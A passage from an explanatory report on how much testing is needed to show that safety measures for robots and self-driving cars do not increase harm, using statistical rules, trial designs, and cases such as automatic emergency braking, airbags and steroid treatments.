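The chatbots had no bodies, cameras or motors, and the experiment tested instructions placed before a conversation, not safety training. Nobody can infer from it how often a Japanese-speaking robot would hurt someone, with or without such instructions.

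Fukui's results give a company good reason to test a robot's safety instructions in every language its customers speak, especially after changing the model. Running the same few hundred commands in Japanese as in English would take little effort. The results are a much weaker justification for leaving the instructions off every robot in Japan until somebody has proved them harmless.

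## How much testing it takes to show that a measure does not worsen outcomes

If a developer has to prove that a safety measure will never hurt anyone, no test is long enough. A robot that works for 1,000 hours without injuring anybody might still injure someone once in every 5,000 hours. After a million hours without an injury, the true rate might still be once in every 5 million.

Requiring that a measure never hurt anyone is also a poor standard. *The Application Matters*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, illustrates this with Russian roulette. A player can swap a six-chamber revolver for a seven-chamber one, each holding one bullet, which lowers the risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. There is a 6 in 42 chance that the old gun would have killed the player and the new one does not, and a 5 in 42 chance of the reverse. Someone who gives a death caused by the swap twice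 the weight of a life saved will therefore keep the more dangerous gun.

It makes more sense to ask whether a measure increases total harm, but no test can settle that exactly either. Two identical fleets will rarely injure the same number of people in a year, so a small real increase can be mistaken for chance variation. A test can only rule out an increase larger than some margin, and choosing that margin is partly an ethical decision. For a fleet that injures 800 people a year, a 20% margin means accepting that a measure could pass the test and still lead to as many as 160 more people being injured each year.

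### Counting hours without an injury

Some injuries can only come from the measure, such as those from a humanoid that falls on someone because of its own emergency stop. A developer can look for these without a comparison group. Suppose they happen at a rate of r per hour, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The developer wants a test so long that, if the rate were as high as r, a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

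e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

It therefore takes about 30,000 hours without such an injury to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours. The rule also works for miles, test runs or patients. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000 patients.

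Cruise estimated that, without a software update, a crash like its 2023 one could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles (Krisher, 2023, *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). Showing by driving alone that the update had brought the rate below one in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without such a crash, and showing that it was below one in 100 million would take 300 million.

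*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would require 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

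Fleets have grown much larger since then. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European approval of its supervised driving system, reports that cars drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 50 days. But most of those miles came from customers using the released system, with a human driver responsible for intervening. A company can collect evidence this quickly only if very many people already use the product.

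The 3/r rule also gives only the minimum number of test hours. If one injury happens during the test, the developer needs about 4.7/r hours. Even a measure that causes injuries at half the permitted rate has a 78% chance of causing at least one in the first 3/r hours, and so of failing at the first attempt.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every injury. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If staff report only half of the injuries, the test has to be twice as long. If engineers change the software halfway through, the hours before the change are evidence about a version that will no longer be used.

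### Comparing two groups of robots

Most backfires are harder to identify because they cause injuries that also happen without the measure. If a delivery robot with a guardrail collides with a cyclist, it may be impossible to tell whether the guardrail caused the collision. The methoxyflurane researchers had a similar problem. They expected about 16 liver events, so they added comparison patients who had not received the drug.

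A developer can do the same with a non-inferiority test on two equal groups of robots, one with the measure and one without. The usual design allows a 5% chance of passing a measure that increases injuries by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that makes no difference. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 on the standard normal curve. If each group has E injuries, the logarithm of the ratio between them has a standard error of about √(2/E). For a margin m, the number of injuries needed in each group is therefore:

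E = 2 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / ln(1 + m))²

The table assumes one injury per 10,000 hours.

| Increase to rule out | Injuries needed per group | Hours needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 26 | 260,000 |
| 50% | 75 | 750,000 |
| 20% | 372 | 3.7 million |
| 10% | 1,361 | 13.6 million |
| 1% | 125,000 | 1.25 billion |

Halving a small margin roughly quadruples the amount of testing needed. A company with 1,000 robots in each group, each working 4,000 hours a year, could rule out a 20% increase in about 11 months. With 100 robots in each group, it would need more than nine years.

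These figures assume a measure that makes no difference to injuries. A measure that works well needs much less testing, because its results lie further from the margin. If it halves injuries, the developer can rule out a 20% increase with about 24 injuries in the unprotected group and 12 in the protected one. That takes about 240,000 hours per group, which a company with 120 robots could complete in a year. Requiring proof therefore delays weakly helpful measures much longer than strongly helpful ones, which is some reassurance for anyone worried about the cost of testing.

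The same method applies to a provisional deployment. Suppose a company fits a guardrail to 200 of its 2,000 delivery robots for six months, and each robot works 1,800 hours in that time. At one injury per 10,000 hours, the company can expect 36 injuries among the 200 and 324 among the rest. If the guardrail makes no difference, the trial has an 80% chance of ruling out an increase in the injury rate of about 55% or more. The trial could detect a large increase, but it would probably miss an increase of 20%.

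Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. Their calculation treats the human rate as known, and measuring it in a second group would take more miles. A non-inferiority test could take fewer if people accepted a rate slightly worse than the human one.

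### Near misses instead of injuries

A developer can shorten the test by counting something more common than injuries. If near misses happen once every 10 hours, collecting 372 per group takes about 3,700 hours per group instead of 3.7 million. Two groups of ten robots each could do that in about a month.

Near misses can stand in for injuries only if the two rise and fall together. Tesla uses activations of automatic emergency braking as one substitute for collisions. Compared with Teslas driven manually with active safety features, cars using its supervised system had 74–84% fewer activations in North America. Their rate of major collisions was 40–69% lower, depending on the type of road. The improvement looks larger when measured by near misses. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison is observational and doesn't account for weather, congestion or time of day, so some of the difference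 may come from drivers using the system where driving was easier.

Counting near misses can also hide harm that the measure itself causes. Suppose an override on a warehouse robot brakes early and halves the number of times the robot comes within half a metre of a person, but brakes so hard that boxes sometimes fall on workers. A developer who counts only close approaches will record a large improvement, even if injuries have doubled. The count also has to include near misses that the measure could cause, such as shifting loads, so someone has to think of these before counting starts.

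### Replaying recorded situations

Engineers can get evidence sooner by simulating what a measure would have done in recorded real situations. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, ran a simplified emergency braking system over drone recordings of traffic and found that it would have braked 358 times. They excluded 108 cases in which the recording ended too early to judge. Of the remaining 250, none came from nearly 36,000 kilometres of highway driving, while 169 came from 602 kilometres at intersections. A developer who had replayed only the highway recordings would have had no braking to examine.

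To decide whether each intervention was necessary, Betschinske and Peters had to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not slowed down. They assumed that the driver would have kept to the same path without reacting and that other traffic would have moved as it did in the recording. These assumptions are reasonable over a few seconds but can be wrong. Betschinske and Peters still consider road tests indispensable for finding unknown causes of false alarms.

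The simulated system also never slowed the recorded car, so no vehicle could run into the back of it. Engineers can let the tested car respond, but the recorded traffic still doesn't respond to it. *AETHER* (2026) compared 656 pairs of simulated drives. Each pair had one drive with replayed traffic and one with traffic that could react. The drives with replayed traffic produced 200 collisions with other vehicles in which the tested car was not at fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked hard beforehand in only 6% of them. With reactive traffic, there were about 28 fewer not-at-fault collisions per 100 drives.

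Replaying recorded traffic in simulation has a serious weakness when the measure being tested might brake needlessly. The recorded drivers don't react to the braking, so the simulation can miss rear-end collisions, one of the main dangers, or greatly exaggerate them. Simulated drivers that react are more realistic, but the result then depends on how attentive the programmers have made them.

*TRACE* (2026) reconstructed 52 scenarios, including the road layouts, from American crash data. A developer could replay them to see whether a measure would have prevented those crashes. But even a measure that prevented all 52 might cause crashes on journeys that would otherwise have ended safely, and crash records leave those journeys out. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) questions whether simulations built from written crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

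Replay is more convincing when the outcome depends little on other people's reactions. Sun and colleagues started their simulated humanoid stops from positions a real robot had been in, so only the stop could differ from reality. They also varied physical properties in the simulation to allow for differences from the real world. A developer could test thousands of stops this way without breaking a robot, though a few hundred real stops would still be a sensible check.

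### Running a measure silently

A developer can also run a measure in what engineers call shadow mode, where it is installed on working machines and records what it would have done but doesn't control anything. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places shadow mode after simulation and replay but before a limited release.

Silent running can reveal problems that isolated tests miss, because the software receives live data with real delays. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software of embodied AI agents both ways. On average, the silent stage of each experimental run revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drift from the agents' policies that isolated testing had missed.

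In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) examined recordings from 20 Volvo city buses in London whose emergency braking system ran without applying the brakes. The recordings covered December 2023 to May 2026, and most of the 3,151 usable files each contained a driver's shift or a similar block of service. The system would have braked hard 123 times at more than 10 kilometres an hour. Gong and Wang classed 63 of these, or 51%, as false positives.

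That percentage depends heavily on the definition of a false positive. An intervention counted as false if the estimated time to a collision was too long, or if the driver didn't brake within 1.2 seconds. But a driver who doesn't brake may be distracted, which is when emergency braking is most useful. In 21 cases, the lack of braking was the only reason for classing the intervention as false. If all 21 were justified, the share of false positives would fall to 34%.

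The definition could also miss false positives. The radar had no identifiable target ahead in 60 of the 123 cases, but Gong and Wang classed 43 of those as correct because the driver was braking and there was no collision time to calculate. If all 43 were false, the share of false positives would rise to 86%. Video could have settled many of these cases, but it was available for only one of the 123.

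Silent running also can't show what happens after an intervention, such as whether standing passengers fall or how drivers react. The interventions were unevenly spread, with 37 on one bus and none on six others. Near misses on robots may cluster in the same way. If they do, a test needs more hours than the formula gives, because the formula treats each event as independent.

### Releasing a measure to randomly chosen machines

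Developers can observe those consequences directly only by letting the measure act. In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group of machines and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, recommends agreeing in advance on the results that will pause the release, such as a rise in software restarts. Sanghi, an engineer at the vehicle company Cyngn, gives the example of an update that works correctly but leaves some computers with too little spare capacity, so their software occasionally drops out. Engineers can notice the pattern in a small first group and fix the problem cheaply.

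Sanghi doesn't report measured results or discuss choosing the machines at random. Random choice matters because a developer might otherwise start with its newest robots or quietest warehouses, then mistake their low injury rate for an effect of the measure. Researchers already run randomised trials of road safety measures. AAA Foundation's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) examined whether feedback and incentives could make human drivers safer. Randomising an override would be easier in one respect, since the robots assigned to it would apply it automatically.

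Field data can provide good evidence of large effects even without randomisation. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, in a study with General Motors, found that a set of reversing aids, including automatic braking, reduced reversing crashes by 86%, while lane-change alerts reduced lane-change crashes by 13% (UMTRI, 2026). Differences between the drivers of equipped and unequipped cars could plausibly explain much of the 13% reduction, but probably not the 86% reduction.

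A trial that randomises individual robots can understate harm when the robots share a building. If half of them have an override that makes them stop suddenly, the other half may have to swerve around them. Injuries would then rise in both groups, and comparing the groups would miss some of the harm. The developer could randomise whole warehouses instead, but would need many of them because injury rates vary from one warehouse to another.

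The three methods would have different chances of finding the backfires below:

| Possible backfire | Replay | Silent running | Randomised staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi pulls over with someone underneath | Yes, if engineers include that situation | Only if such a crash happens during the trial and someone reviews it | Probably not, because it is too rare |
| Needless braking throws bus passengers to the floor | Only if the simulation includes passengers | Finds the braking but not the falls | Yes, if falls are common enough |
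| Requests for remote help overwhelm the staff | Only if engineers simulate the whole fleet | Yes, if the cars log the requests they would send and a large power cut happens | Probably not while the group is small |
| Managers remove a fence because they trust the guardrail | No | No | Only if they remove it during the trial |

A backlog of requests like Waymo's builds up only when many cars need help at once, so the first weeks at full scale need monitoring too.

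### What a developer can prove before release

A developer can reasonably be asked to prove claims about situations that engineers can create on purpose. Suppose a car pulls over after a fault once every 10,000 hours, and the manoeuvre injures someone one time in 20. That is one injury every 200,000 hours, and it would take about 600,000 hours of ordinary driving to show that the rate was lower. On a test track, engineers could cause the fault themselves and would need only about 60 runs with dummies, all without a simulated injury. But those runs would not have revealed the danger in Cruise's pull-over if none of them included a dummy under the car.

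The developer can also estimate how often the measure will intervene, because interventions are usually much more common than injuries. Running the measure silently on a few dozen machines may be enough. Deciding how many interventions are unnecessary is harder, as the London buses show, so the developer should keep video or other records that an outsider can check.

Before release, a company can show much less about injuries. If it runs ten test robots for 2,000 hours each in a year and the measure causes no injuries of a new kind, it can show that such injuries happen less than once in about 6,700 hours. If it then releases the measure to 2,000 robots that work a total of 8 million hours a year, there could still be up to 1,200 such injuries annually. The test could rule out a disastrous measure, but a regulator shouldn't accept it as proof that the measure is harmless.

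We can learn only from real-world use whether total injuries have risen by 20%, whether a very rare accident has become more common, or whether people have become careless because they trust the measure. A rule that demands this evidence before release would block most measures indefinitely, including many that work. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about self-driving cars. They recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates, with scheduled safety reviews. The developer of a safety measure could be required to pass the track tests and silent running first, then keep a randomly chosen comparison group without the measure and report injuries from both groups until the results meet the agreed margin.

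## What waiting for evidence costs, and the case of automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in American cars is one of the best-documented examples of the harm done by delaying a safety measure. The system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently. It resembles a robot's override, but it has been in use long enough for researchers to measure its effects.

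### The carmakers' commitment

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new light vehicles. Together they sold more than 99% of such vehicles in the United States. Nobody required them to prove first that the braking would do no harm. On 2 December 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* announced that they had reached the last target, which covered heavy pickups and vans.

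The commitment set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 in both. A car could therefore approach an obstacle at 25 miles per hour, hit it at 15 and still pass. But automatic emergency braking spread quickly, and about 90% of new light vehicles had it by 2022.

MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, used police reports on 21.2 million crashes and found that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. If carmakers had held the early systems back until the later ones were ready, drivers would have gone about six years without most of the benefit the later systems provide.

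Braking for pedestrians has been less effective. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that it reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars by 9%. Carmakers including General Motors, Ford and Toyota contributed data to the study and benefit from a good result. The study also didn't assign the braking to cars at random. Neither problem is likely to explain a 49% reduction, though either could matter for one of 9%.

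### Braking for no reason

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating Hondas that braked with nothing in front of them. By April 2024 the investigation covered nearly 3 million cars and 1,294 complaints, with 47 reported crashes and 112 reported injuries, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. NHTSA (2024) wrote that the crashes and injuries "may relate to the alleged defect". A second investigation, which NHTSA moved to a more detailed stage in 2025, covered 295,125 Hondas of other models. It had 475 reports, which included three crashes and eight injuries but no deaths.

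A rough calculation suggests that the braking still prevents far more harm than it causes. From 2016 to 2019, light vehicles ran into the back of other light vehicles about 1.12 million times a year, injuring about 143,000 people a year. Americans had about 250 million light vehicles, so 3 million typical ones would have caused about 13,400 of those crashes and 1,700 of the injuries each year. If the braking cuts both by 49%, it prevents about 6,600 crashes and 840 injuries a year, or about 26,000 crashes and 3,400 injuries over four years.

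The needless braking would cancel this benefit only if it caused about 30 times as many injuries as people reported. That is possible, since the hospitals Wiener described missed 19 in 20 of the injuries their medicines caused. But drivers have good reason to complain when their car brakes for nothing and is hit from behind, and some of the complaints may have had other causes.

### What the 2024 rule requires

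In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking. The resulting rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, came out in 2024 and is much stricter than the commitment. On a test track, a car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 50 miles per hour if the driver doesn't brake, and at up to 62 if the driver does. It must also avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in the dark. A car that fails a single run fails the standard. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn automatic braking off.

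The rule also has two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 50 miles per hour over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks, which can confuse some sensors. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars in the lanes on either side. In both tests, the system may add no more than 0.25g of deceleration to any braking by the driver. That limit is about a quarter of the deceleration in the hardest stop a car can make on a dry road.

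Passing these two tests shows little about how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads. A suppliers' group objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any particular test. NHTSA describes the tests as "by no means comprehensive" and keeps them mainly to stop known faults from returning. The rule therefore requires much stronger evidence that the braking works than evidence that it does no harm, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices.

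NHTSA considered two other ways to control false activation. Manufacturers would have kept documents showing that they had followed a process such as ISO 21448, or cars would have stored data whenever the system cut their speed by more than 12 miles per hour. The stored data would have given investigators much of the evidence they need to judge a complaint, but Volkswagen replied that investigators would usually need camera footage too, which most current cars can't store. NHTSA adopted neither option and relies instead on its power to treat excessive false braking as a safety defect, so the agency has to find the harm after the cars are on sale.

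### The petitions and the lawsuit

In June 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Toyota and Volkswagen also filed petitions. The carmakers wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 6 miles per hour, to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five out of seven runs, and to allow an off switch.

Much of the argument was about whether anyone could meet the standard. NHTSA had tested six 2023 models, and one avoided contact at every speed in every scenario. The Alliance pointed out that even this car had hit the target in some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA (2024) replied that the car cost less than the market average and that its maker hadn't designed it for the rule. The agency also cited IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 43 miles per hour. The share of models that avoided it in every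 run rose from 10% for 2023 to 56% for 2024.

In November 2024 NHTSA clarified a few small points but refused the main requests. The Alliance sued on 17 January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and told agencies to review recent rules. The court put the case on hold that February at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing to give carmakers two more years.

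### The proposed delay

The government published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would give large carmakers until 1 September 2031 instead of 1 September 2029, and the public has 60 days to comment. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final.

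NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said this was because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and more time would ensure the systems are "thoroughly tested, reliable, and trusted". The agency cites early tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

These tests show that many cars would fail the standard, but they don't show that the cars' braking is dangerous. A system that reduces a 60-mile-per-hour impact to 15 fails the test but may save a life. NHTSA also says the extension prevents a premature rollout of technology that doesn't yet meet the standard. But carmakers already sell that technology and may keep selling it until the deadline, which the extension would move back two years.

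A better argument for the delay is that carmakers rushing to meet the deadline might accept more false positives, producing systems that brake when they don't need to. A car that brakes at 0.9g needs about 7 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and 28 metres from 50. It therefore has to start braking about 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle at the lower speed, and 1.3 seconds before at the higher speed. In the extra time, the driver might steer around the obstacle or the vehicle ahead might move away, so the system has to brake when it is less certain of a crash. NHTSA is asking for data on this risk but has included none in its announcement.

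Safety advocates want to keep the original deadline. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension "an unnecessary delay" and points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply. It also says that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking, and that the same department is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers can comply, because it includes systems that meet only the 2016 commitment. The IIHS results are stronger evidence because they show how much the cars improved in a single model year.

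Carmakers can fit automatic emergency braking without permission and exceed the standard whenever they like, so delaying a requirement would not keep the braking off the road, though both sides talk as if it would. They disagree about whether the law should require it, how well it must perform, and when carmakers must comply. The objection that a burden of evidence leaves people unprotected during testing therefore applies here only to protection that carmakers would not provide voluntarily.

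### What two more years would cost

NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries "a year", but according to the detailed analysis, these are the benefits over the working life of the vehicles built in one model year. Rear-end crashes account for about 124 of the lives saved and pedestrian crashes for 238. About 84% of the prevented injuries are minor. The benefit would reach about 362 lives each calendar year only once nearly every vehicle on the road met the standard, which could take 20 years or more.

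The estimate covers the rule's requirements, not automatic braking in general. NHTSA calculated the costs by comparing vehicles that meet the standard with vehicles whose automatic braking doesn't have to meet any performance standard. The benefits make sense only if they are based on a similar comparison, because nearly all new cars already have some automatic braking.

A two-year delay affects two model years, so the most it could cost on these figures is 2 × 362 = 724 lives. That assumes every vehicle built in those years would meet the standard under the 2029 deadline and that none would under the 2031 one. If some carmakers comply early anyway, the cost is lower:

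| Share of new vehicles that fall short because of the delay | Lives lost | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 724 | 48,600 |
| Three quarters | 543 | 36,500 |
| Half | 362 | 24,300 |
| A quarter | 181 | 12,200 |

Nobody knows what share of new vehicles will meet the standard in 2029. In 2024 NHTSA found that most new vehicles failed at least one requirement. In IIHS ratings of pedestrian braking on 2023 models, only 17% avoided the dummy in every daytime test and 11% in every test at night. But NHTSA expected many carmakers to comply before the deadline as they redesigned their models. An estimate of about 200 to 700 lives lost by waiting, spread over perhaps two decades, seems reasonable. The number could be lower, because a car that narrowly fails the standard still provides much of the benefit.

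The delay might also save lives if it prevents needless braking. Americans buy about 16 million new light vehicles a year, so the largest estimate, 724 lives, is one life for every 44,000 vehicles sold in two years. To cancel it, hurried systems would have to cause one extra death for every 44,000 vehicles over the vehicles' lives. At that rate, the 295,125 Hondas in the second investigation would eventually cause about seven extra deaths. NHTSA knew of none, but the Hondas were only a few years old, so this is weak evidence.

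### Airbags

American regulators first proposed automatic crash protection, including airbags, around 1970. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to provide it, but cancelled the order in 1981 and had to reconsider after the Supreme Court ruled against the cancellation in 1983. Airbags for both front seats were not required in all new cars until the 1998 model year.

The delay led to many deaths. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, including about 2,800 that year. In 1977, the government had forecast that automatic protection of all kinds would save about 12,000 lives a year. That forecast was higher partly because few people wore seat belts at the time. But even if it was ten times too high, each model year without the protection led to about 1,200 more deaths.

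NHTSA also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Many of those killed were children or small adults. The government's crash test required the airbag to protect an average-sized man who wasn't wearing a seat belt, so it had to inflate with great force. Engineers already knew about the danger. Patrick and Nyquist had published a paper in 1972 on what airbags do to a child who is out of position.

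In 1997 NHTSA changed the test so that carmakers could fit less forceful airbags, and it later required airbags that adjust to the person in the seat. Nearly 90% of the 290 deaths were in vehicles built before the 1998 model year.

Total harm would have been lower if the government had required airbags earlier and tested them with child dummies close to the dashboard. Those tests would have taken weeks or months, while the political and legal dispute lasted more than a decade, so most of the delay did nothing to protect children.

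### Steroids for head injury and for premature birth

For about 30 years, many doctors gave steroids to people with serious head injuries because they expected the drugs to reduce swelling in the brain. In 1997 Alderson and Roberts combined the results of 13 trials, which included about 2,000 patients in total, and could not tell whether the treatment helped or harmed.

The CRASH trial (2004) then randomly gave about 10,000 patients either a steroid or a placebo. Within two weeks, 21.1% of the steroid group had died, compared with 17.9% of the placebo group. The steroid therefore caused about one extra death for every 31 people treated, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

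No doctor could have noticed this harm while treating patients, because about 21 in 100 would die with the steroid and 18 in 100 without it, and every death would look like the result of the injury. It is much easier to recognise that an airbag killed a child in a minor crash. In the deploy-or-test inequality, the time until somebody notices that a measure has backfired was a few years for airbags and decades for the steroids.

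Doctors made the opposite error with steroids for women about to give birth prematurely. The drugs help the baby's lungs mature. In 1972 Liggins and Howie reported a trial in New Zealand in which 3.2% of babies in the treated group died soon after birth, compared with 15.0% in the untreated group. Further trials supported the result, but many doctors still worried about infection and long-term harm, and thousands of babies probably died because their mothers weren't treated. In 1994 an American expert panel found that fewer than one in five eligible women were receiving the treatment.

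The first good evidence in this case arrived in 1972, and the mistake was not acting on it, although people often cite the case as an example of waiting too long for evidence. A rule that required a trial first, and required doctors to act on a good result, would have delayed the treatment by a few years at most. The same rule would have prevented most of the deaths caused by steroids for head injury, if anyone had run a large enough trial.

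The treatment for premature birth doesn't help everywhere, either. In a trial published in 2015, researchers promoted it in poorer areas of six countries, where health workers often couldn't tell which births would be premature. Newborn deaths rose from 23.9 to 27.4 per 1,000 live births. In a later trial in better-equipped hospitals in poorer countries, the treatment saved lives.

### RAND's model of waiting for better self-driving cars

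In 2017, Kalra and Groves published *The Enemy of Good*, which compares allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled scenarios in which the cars spread and improved at different rates. Over the long run, waiting saved no lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

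RAND's result depends on self-driving cars being safer than human drivers when they are introduced. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and self-driving cars take over a tenth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent 400 deaths a year, while cars that are 10% more dangerous would cause 400 more. RAND's model covers only safer cars, but the main question about an untested safety measure is often whether it reduces harm or adds to it.

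The model is also partly out of date, because its early scenario had the cars going on sale in 2020. It compares whole driving systems with human drivers, so it can't show whether a company should add a pull-over manoeuvre or a guardrail to a car that already drives itself. But it does show that waiting for something to be nearly perfect can do great harm once there is good evidence that it helps.

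### When waiting was the larger error

For airbags, waiting for evidence did more harm than acting, and the same would have been true of automatic braking. Both prevented a common kind of injury in an obvious physical way, by cushioning a person or slowing a car. People could also recognise the harm these devices did, so engineers had a chance to fix it. With steroids before premature birth, waiting was the larger error because good trials had already shown the benefit.

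Using steroids for head injury before there was good evidence was a larger error than waiting would have been. The only reason to expect a benefit was a theory that steroids would reduce swelling, and the extra deaths were hard to notice because many patients would have died anyway.

Four cases can't show which error is more frequent, especially because people remember the cases where an error was very large. Suppose that of 100 proposed safety measures, 80 help a little, 15 make no difference and five do serious harm. If textbooks describe only the five harmful ones and the five whose delay led to the most deaths, readers may conclude that half of safety measures do serious harm, when only 5% do.

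The bias can also work the other way. Researchers could measure the effect of automatic braking because millions of cars had it, and companies don't usually install a measure on millions of machines if it failed badly in early use. And no one writes the history of a measure that a company tested, found harmful and quietly dropped, though testing first was right in that case.

A fairer sample would include every measure tested, whatever the result. In 2012, Djulbegovic and colleagues came close to this for medicine by reviewing groups of publicly funded trials, including unpublished ones. New treatments did better than established ones slightly more than half the time, but seldom by much. That figure doesn't apply to robots, because researchers usually run such trials when they are unsure which treatment is better, and they compare the new treatment with another treatment rather than with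 nothing. To get a similar figure for embodied AI, companies would have to register each safety measure before testing it and publish the result even if they then abandoned the measure.
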